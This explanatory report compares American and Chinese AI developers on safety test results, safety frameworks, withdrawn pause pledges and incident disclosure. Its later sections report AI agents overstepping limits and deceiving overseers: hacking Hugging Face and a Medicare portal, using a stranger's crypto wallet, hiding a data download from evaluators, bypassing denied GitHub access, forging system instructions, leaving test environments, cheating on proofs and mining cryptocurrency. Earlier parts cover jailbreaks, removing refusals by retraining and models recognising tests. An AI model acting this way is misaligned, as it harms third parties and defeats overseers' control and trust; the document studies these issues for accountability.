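A bigger problem is that the tests of malicious requests, biology and hijacking are private, so nobody else can repeat them, though this also prevents developers from training their models on the questions. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

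SaferAI, which is independent of government, was harsher about GLM-5.2's safeguards. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive hacking tasks, or any of the biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

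SaferAI and CAISI probably tested different things, which would explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals from GLM-5.2 while CAISI found that it refused most malicious hacking requests. Those requests were openly malicious, and a model has less reason to refuse tasks that could be legitimate. CAISI also recorded no refusals on the ten attack-building tasks. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to depend heavily on whether the user states a harmful purpose.

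### Nine companies on the same tests

One model can't represent all of a country's developers. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models (11 American, five Chinese and two French). The researchers work at universities and institutes in North America and Europe, and several belong to a group called EuroSafeAI.

The researchers sorted 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks into four kinds of risk. They reworded each item in several ways and asked the model to reconsider its first answer. Then they put the same request into a realistic work situation, with a job description for the model, documents to read and pressure to finish the task.

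The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. For each item, the researchers counted only the model's worst response. This suits a test of misuse, because an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request.

| Company | Country | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
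| OpenAI | US | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | US | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | China | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Google | US | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Alibaba | China | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Meta | US | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral | France | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

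The five American companies average 57 and the three Chinese companies 46, a gap of 11 points. The gaps between companies from the same country can be larger, with 40 points between Anthropic and Meta and 28 between Z.ai and DeepSeek. A user can therefore learn much more about a model from its developer than from its country of origin.

The gap between the countries also varies by risk. It is 18 points for weapons and 16 for cyberattacks, but about five for loss of control and four for manipulation. Z.ai did slightly better than OpenAI on loss of control. The leading American companies may have worked hardest on weapons and cyberattacks because their safety frameworks focus on them.

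The choice of models affects these averages. Meta's score comes from Llama 4 Maverick and the small Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, rather than from its newer Muse Spark. Leaving Meta out would raise the American average to 63 and widen the gap to about 16 points. Anthropic's and Alibaba's scores also come from smaller models than their flagships.

The way testers ask also affects the scores. The American models average 80 on the benchmark questions in their original wording and 79 in the working situations, while the Chinese average falls from 77 to 68. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 on the original questions, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 80. In the working situations, Qwen fell to 64 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88.

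DeepSeek's V4 Pro dropped even further, from 72 to 52. Z.ai's GLM-5 improved from 80 to 86, so the weakness isn't common to all Chinese models. Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both lost 12 points or more.

These results may help explain why Chinese and American models scored so similarly on the public benchmarks in the AI Safety Index. Models may have seen public questions during training, which is why Emmerson and colleagues left the original questions out of their final scores. Models may also have learned to refuse requests that look like test questions, but not the same requests in a long work document.

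Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, did most of the grading that needed judgement. Those companies' models also came top, so there may have been favouritism. The researchers compared the AI graders with two people on a sample of fewer than 100 responses. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.82 with each other, and the AI graders scored 0.78 and 0.79 with the people. The graders therefore seem reliable overall, but the check didn't compare how they treated different companies' models.

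Rewording can also change what a question tests. A human checker found that 83% of a sample of reworded questions still tested the same harm as the original. For manipulation, the share was 67%, so small differences in that column mean little.

### Does a more capable model count as less safe?

The scores above measure only how models behave. A model that can barely write code is less dangerous than an expert hacker with the same refusal rate, so the researchers let users take capability into account as well. Their formula combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100:

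score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses the weight *w*, from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only lack of capability counts. For example, a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 40 scores 60 whether *w* is 0 or 0.5. A better-behaved but more capable model, with a safety score of 70 and a capability of 60, scores 70 when *w* is 0 but about 53 when *w* is 0.5, so the change in weight reverses their ranking.

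The first ranking is more useful for judging how much care a developer has taken, and the second for judging how much damage a model could do. Since the strongest closed models are American, counting capability would tend to reduce or reverse the American lead.

Concordia AI, based in Beijing, publishes a capability score, a safety score and a risk index for each model on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

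*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, even when the measure included capability. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the risk from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons rose early in the year and then fell. The steepest increases were in loss of control for xAI's Grok and in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

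This evidence is useful because Concordia AI has no obvious national reason to rank American models first. It also agrees with the European results on the main points, which are that OpenAI and Anthropic lead and that the other companies don't divide clearly by country.

Concordia AI also found that models trained to reason step by step were far more capable than those that weren't, but only about as safe. Developers in both countries therefore seem to have added dangerous abilities faster than they improved safeguards.

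According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. After launching version 2.0 of the platform in July, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from the new version's methods, so it's risky to compare the new indices directly with the old ones.

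### Safeguards on a downloaded model

The gap may have more to do with whether a company releases its models' weights than with its nationality. On Emmerson and colleagues' worst-case scores, the seven closed American models average 65. The four open-weight American models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, average 46. The five Chinese models, at least four of which are open-weight, average 47.

The sample is small, and the old Llama model lowers the average for open-weight American models. Without it, that average would be 50, still much closer to the Chinese models' average than to that of the closed American models. OpenAI's open-weight model scored 66, about the same as its closed ones, so open-weight models don't have to have weak safeguards.

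Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can get around even strong safeguards. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs filters that check what users ask and what the model answers.

People who download a model get only the first layer and can choose whether to add filters. They can also weaken or remove the model's refusals with further training, because those refusals are part of the same parameters as everything else it has learned. This takes some skill and computing power, but far less than building a model, and one person can share the altered version with everyone else.

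For this reason, CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easy the model is to misuse. It tested what people could get by asking, without changing the model. A high refusal rate still protects against casual misuse and spares ordinary users dangerous advice the chatbot might otherwise give, but it is very weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker.

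The same applies to American open-weight models such as Google's Gemma. It matters more for Chinese companies because they release some of their most capable models with open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks.

The main protection against a dangerous open-weight model may therefore be that it arrives later than the best closed models. AISI points out that defenders with early access to those closed models can fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For GLM-5.2, the delay was about four months on narrow hacking tasks. That isn't long for organisations such as hospitals, which may need months to update their computers.

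### Attacks that work on everyone

A model with a good average score can still do badly against a skilled attacker. Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*. The two Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which handles text and images, and ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4.5. The four American models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro.

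Under deliberate attack, the models responded safely less than 6% of the time in the worst cases. The study, submitted by Xingjun Ma of Fudan University in Shanghai, is one of the few comparisons to include ByteDance.

Britain's AISI, which had much better access, similarly found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the strength of the safeguards varied between models. An American lead in safeguards therefore means that an attack takes more time and skill, not that the American models are secure. The added difficulty is valuable if most would-be attackers give up.

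Emmerson and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. Every model's score fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only its worst response to each item instead of the average. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 15 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 29, so the Chinese model was less consistent as well as weaker on average.

### China's own testing

China's government also has a testing programme, but it publishes much less that the public can compare. CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry that runs the programme, left the model names off most of its 2025 results for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

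Anonymous results can show how much the models differ or whether the group is improving, but not whether DeepSeek did worse than Alibaba. Since each family contains several models, readers also can't tell whether a bad score belongs to a flagship with millions of users or to a small, old version with hardly any.

Naming the models would help buyers in China, but it wouldn't show how Chinese and American companies compare, because all the models tested were Chinese. To compare them, CAICT would have to test American models too, or publish its tests so that others could.

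CAICT may have good reason to withhold names, since companies might cooperate more readily and discuss failures more openly if they don't expect public embarrassment. But the ministry also has an interest in the success of China's AI industry, just as the US Commerce Department does in America's. The American centre named the Chinese models that did badly, while CAICT mostly withheld their names, and each choice suited the government concerned.

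### When a model recognises the test

Neo Research found that models from both countries can recognise when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so any safety score could be too high. If some companies' models recognise tests more often than others', the rankings could also be wrong.

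## Safety frameworks and voluntary pledges

A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. By mid-2026 all five American developers had published one, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four of the five American companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous.

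### What outsiders need to know

To check whether a company has followed its framework, outsiders need to know which risks the framework covers, what level of ability counts as too dangerous, what the company must do at that level, and who decides.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls and safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

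OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for both weapons and hacking, and its safety framework sets out the safeguards that a High rating requires, so readers can look for them. Without the framework, readers couldn't tell from the test scores what OpenAI ought to do next.

Google DeepMind is more specific about model theft. It matches dangerous abilities to security levels developed by RAND, an American think tank, and recommends the second-highest level for a model that could automate AI research. But it doesn't name the person or committee who makes the final decision on a release.

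xAI sets some numerical thresholds, but according to the Future of Life Institute it doesn't say which safeguards they trigger or who decides. It also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified. xAI could therefore release almost any model without clearly breaking its framework.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's researchers score each of their 65 criteria from 0%, if the company doesn't mention it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts, which cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores because they based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety rules.

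OpenAI's framework is a convenient example because the version SaferAI scored, from April 2025, was still current in mid-2026. It got 33% overall.

OpenAI scored 32% for identifying risks, the highest of the 12 companies. It scored well for covering known dangers, partly because it divides loss of control into smaller risks, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests. But none of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, has a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet.

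OpenAI scored 28% for analysing risks. It calls a harm severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its threshold for AI self-improvement is unusually precise. Self-improvement becomes Critical when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

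OpenAI scored 38% for treating risks, including 90% for explaining how it will bring out a model's full abilities during tests. It lost marks for listing "potential safeguards" without committing to them. Like all the other companies, it scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside testers publish. In practice, OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.

OpenAI scored 35% for governing risks. It earned 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, but zero for internal audits and for having a senior executive in charge of risk.

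| Company | Identifying (%) | Analysing (%) | Treating (%) | Governing (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Median of all 12 companies | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47 | 28 | 54 | 75 | 51 |

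SaferAI rated no Chinese company. Of the companies outside this comparison, G42 did best with 24% and the Canadian company Cohere did worst with 8%.

SaferAI calculates that a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 51%. The true figure is probably higher, because SaferAI gives this hypothetical company 28% for analysing risks, the same as OpenAI's own score. On one criterion in that category, saying how secure a dangerous model has to be, OpenAI got only 10% and G42 got 90%, so combining the two companies' best answers should give more than 28%.

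SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The rankings differ because SaferAI scores only the text of the framework, and Meta makes firmer commitments than Google DeepMind, which often writes that it "may" do something. SaferAI also checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it would work, so a company can score well with thresholds so high that no model would reach them until it was too late.

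The scores are for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Google DeepMind and Meta have also published new versions of their policies. SaferAI updated its ratings site in July 2026, so the scores there may differ.

### Who has a framework

| Company | Framework | Latest version, as of July 2026 | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
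| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | the leadership; a board committee can reverse it |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | an unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 2026 | the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | not stated |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | none | – | – |

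A company doesn't have to be huge to write a safety framework. Magic, an American start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both have one. Cohere's 8% suggests that even a very thin document counts, and Alibaba could presumably produce something similar.

A safety framework can cover open models as well as closed ones. Mistral, which also has no framework, told Axios that the institute's index penalises open developers, because the businesses that use open models can add whatever safety controls they need (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). But the developer still decides whether to release the weights, and it can use a framework to state what would stop a release. Meta's framework covers open-weight releases and requires safeguards to withstand realistic attacks, including further training by people who have downloaded the model.

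Two events in August 2026 brought Chinese developers slightly closer to having frameworks. In one of them, ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team ByteDance set up in 2023, and despite its name, it seems to work mostly on finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. The description includes nothing about severe risks or the power to stop a release.

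Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks because it found a dangerous ability in the model, which is closer to how a safety framework is meant to work. But the decision applied only to that model, and Z.ai didn't say what score would make it delay the next one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that at around the same time, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model that people had already been using under the name Ox Alpha. Without a framework to consult, outsiders can't tell whether Flash had to pass the same checks.

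GLM-5.3 also shows why a framework should specify when to test again. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the improvement to further training (TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026)). But its score for turning software flaws into attacks more than doubled, which a company that tested only new base models would have missed. This is a concern for American companies too, because seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's ratings scored 10% or less for accounting for such improvements.

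China has a detailed framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, but no company wrote it. The framework sets "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or release.

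Any developer could adopt this framework, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public framework of any kind by June 2026. A company that adopted it would still have to name the people who decide when a model has crossed a risk threshold.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counted only one Chinese signatory, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Stelling and colleagues also list MiniMax and 01.AI, probably because companies could join after the summit.

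Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had published the framework they promised and six had not. The six were the American company Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the three Chinese companies.

In 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments published by CAICT, the state research institute that also tests Chinese models.

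| | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI | 17 companies |
| Limits on risk | set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Response to a risk | keep it below the threshold, or don't develop or release the model | outline measures for identifying and reducing it |
| People in charge | assign roles and enough resources | name a leader and set up specialist teams |
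| Frameworks published | 12, none of them Chinese | none by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai |

The Chinese commitments cover problems that are more routine. Companies promise to test how reliable their models are in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, to protect training data from tampering, and to look for security holes in their infrastructure. They also promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which could include the severe risks in American frameworks. But none of the clauses that the Future of Life Institute quotes requires a company to stop developing a model, sets a deadline or names an outside checker.

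Nobody officially enforces the Seoul commitments either, but anyone can check whether a company has kept the main promise by looking for its framework, as METR and SaferAI have done. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a company has put someone in charge of safety or secured its data. Z.ai answered a question about its safety team in an American nonprofit's survey, though the Chinese commitments didn't require it to. Similar answers from all 17 companies would be useful evidence.

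Companies that signed the Seoul commitments and didn't fulfil them broke a promise. Z.ai is one of them, so it probably deserves more criticism on this point than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, even though it has told outsiders more about its safety practices than either company has.

### The weakened promises to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026.

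Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but won't promise to take alone. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic thinks a developer with such a model should be able to show that even attackers backed by powerful states couldn't use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. On security, Anthropic itself promises only to complete ambitious research projects on how to reach that kind of protection.

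Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

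It also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards it would eventually need may be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND calls its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic's broadest argument is that the world could end up less safe if one careful company paused while others carried on than if nobody had paused. The companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

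Competition is a serious argument for dropping a promise to pause, but the ambiguous tests are a weaker one. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the stronger safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Anthropic fears pausing while less careful rivals continue, but acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. It withdrew the promise before keeping it required a large sacrifice, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

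The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had already written in the May 2025 version of its safety framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another company developed a dangerous model without equivalent ones. Stelling and colleagues gave that version 50% for its commitment to stop, the same score they gave OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI allows itself a similar exception. It may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' models if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs. This weakens its commitment, but OpenAI still promises to halt development at the Critical threshold.

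The Future of Life Institute is harsher about Google DeepMind, which it says has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. It also reports that Meta has backed away from its own. The institute's reviewers say all the developers reason that a company needn't apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that some companies judge their risk against their rivals' without justifying this in detail.

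This reasoning can lead every company to lower its standards. Suppose two companies each promise that their models will be a little safer than the other's latest model. If one mistakenly releases a model with weaker safeguards, the other can weaken its own and still keep its promise. The first then has no reason to fix the mistake. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not rise is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

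### What a withdrawn promise is worth

A promise that a company later withdraws can do more harm than no promise, because people make decisions based on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's change broke promises many people had relied on. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment can resign, but can't take back the work they have already done. A lawmaker might also have seen less need for regulation while the largest companies were promising to restrain themselves.

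One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company. Anthropic was the best-known supporter of such frameworks, so its rivals can now cite its retreat when they weaken their own.

The promise did have some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it had its stronger safeguards running by May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required large developers to have them. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and outsiders can confirm the order of events but not that its policy caused the later ones.

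Publication also lets anyone compare Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies and see which commitments the company removed. Anthropic lists its revisions and explained the main one at length, but they take some effort to follow because it published five versions between February and July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, which leaves outsiders to guess whether a company has learned something or just lowered its standards. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them, which people noticed only because xAI had published the draft.

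DeepSeek may have changed its internal limits just as often, or may never have had any, but nobody outside the company can tell. News about companies retreating from safety promises will therefore always be about those that made promises in public, so judging companies by their broken promises favours those that made none in public.

The public still learns more from a withdrawn promise than from no promise at all. People now know that Anthropic won't commit to pausing alone, what it thinks the industry should do, and how far its own plans fall short of that. Anthropic has also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but none of this guarantees that it will stop when it should.

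American companies' remaining promises may also depend on what Chinese companies publish. Anthropic says it will follow its stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI supported having the option to pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. As long as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish no thresholds, it will be hard to show that those conditions have been met.

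## Incident reports and whistleblowing

Incident transparency means telling the public, a regulator or other companies that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Chinese developers have described similar behaviour, but mostly in passing, in technical papers about how they built their models.

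### Why a long list can be a good sign

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on three things:

published reports = incidents × share the company notices × share of those it publishes

Suppose one company's agents misbehave 100 times in a year, and the company notices 60 cases and publishes reports on 30. Another company's agents misbehave 400 times, but it notices only 40 cases and publishes reports on four. The second company has fewer published reports even though its agents misbehave more often.

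OpenAI's list is also selective by design. Under a disclosure framework announced on 16 September 2026, OpenAI prioritises new kinds of misbehaviour, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Repeated cases of a familiar problem might therefore never appear, and OpenAI warns that the reports don't reflect how often its models misbehave.

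An index should therefore score how quickly the company told the people affected, whether it disclosed the incident before someone else did, and whether it has a clear rule for what it publishes. It shouldn't add or subtract points for the number of reports, but it should consider how detailed they are. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators may need to explain an incident, including logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used.

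The Future of Life Institute assesses incident reporting under Information Sharing and companies' handling of actual harm under Current Harms. Separating the two makes sense, but a company that reveals a previously unknown incident could raise its Information Sharing score while lowering its Current Harms score. The latest grades don't reflect the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed from July onwards, because the institute had already finished collecting evidence.

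### What American companies have disclosed

American companies began by reporting how people misused their models. The institute lists nine such reports from OpenAI since February 2024, three from Anthropic in 2025 and one from Google. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to warn each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what. The institute found no incident reports or sharing arrangements at xAI.

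In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a full technical report and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what had happened. But it learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*).

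In the same month, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents getting into outside systems.

OpenAI also disclosed a near miss it had caught internally, the kind outsiders would never hear about unless the company told them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways OpenAI's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

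OpenAI was less open about an incident in which its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. It knew about the edits for weeks but said nothing until researchers published the evidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case resembled others it had already shared. That is a poor reason for not telling the people whose website the agents had taken over, though it may be a fair reason for leaving the case out of a research report.

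Under the September framework, any OpenAI employee can propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI no longer waits until it has fixed a problem before publishing it. It discovered at least three of the first six cases on 25 May, nearly four months before it published them, going by the dates in Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

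Reports of four more cases, all from June, followed in October. In one, an agent found details of a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used the wallet to buy something it needed for its task. In another, an agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't mention it to the evaluators. OpenAI didn't discover three of the four cases until August or September.

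### The Medicare breach

One of OpenAI's agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government released to parliament:

- 19 June: The agent hacks the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
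- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: Government staff notice the email during a daily check.

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised OpenAI's delay.

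OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, including at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. During the earlier part of the delay, neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the breach. The last 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A few months earlier, OpenAI had said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident.

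The breach did little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". A simple count of incidents would give this breach the same weight as one that exposed millions of medical histories.

Outsiders keep their own lists of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and engaged in some deception. Such lists can include only documented cases, so they tend to make secretive companies look better.

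### What Chinese technical papers admit

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, looked for similar incidents in technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026. The companies differ a good deal in what they admit:

- DeepSeek gives the most detail. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
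- Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi report that agents used the network access they had been given to look for answers outside the test.
- Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training, but doesn't mention it looking for answers outside the test environment. When an American start-up, Frontier Security, tested K3 with some websites left open, the model went straight to GitHub.
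- MiniMax has been frank about its models cheating on mathematical proofs, but has said nothing about whether they try to leave their test environments.

Alibaba has also published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the test environment to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

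None of the papers describes anything like the Hugging Face hack, and Colville knows of no outside evidence that a Chinese model has carried out a similar attack. Perhaps none has, but OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack until the victim called, and a Chinese company could miss one too.

Victims in China may also be less likely to speak publicly, because China's rules direct reports of serious incidents to the authorities. Hugging Face, by contrast, told the public about the attack before OpenAI published its account. Colville concludes that the technical papers are valuable but aren't a reliable reporting system.

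### Alibaba's mining agent

The fullest Chinese account of an incident is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team about an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker.

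The firewall alerts recurred at irregular intervals. The researchers compared the timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had been mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. In the most serious case, it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the firewall.

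The team then sorted the unsafe behaviour in its records into categories and built training tasks that could elicit similar behaviour, along with examples of how to complete them safely. It also urged other researchers to pay attention to the problem. The team volunteered this account even though it made its own model look dangerous.

As an incident report, though, the account lacks the date, the number of episodes, the amount of computing power lost and the owner of the outside computer. The researchers put it in a section about training data in a long paper from December 2025. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) did not appear until 8 March.

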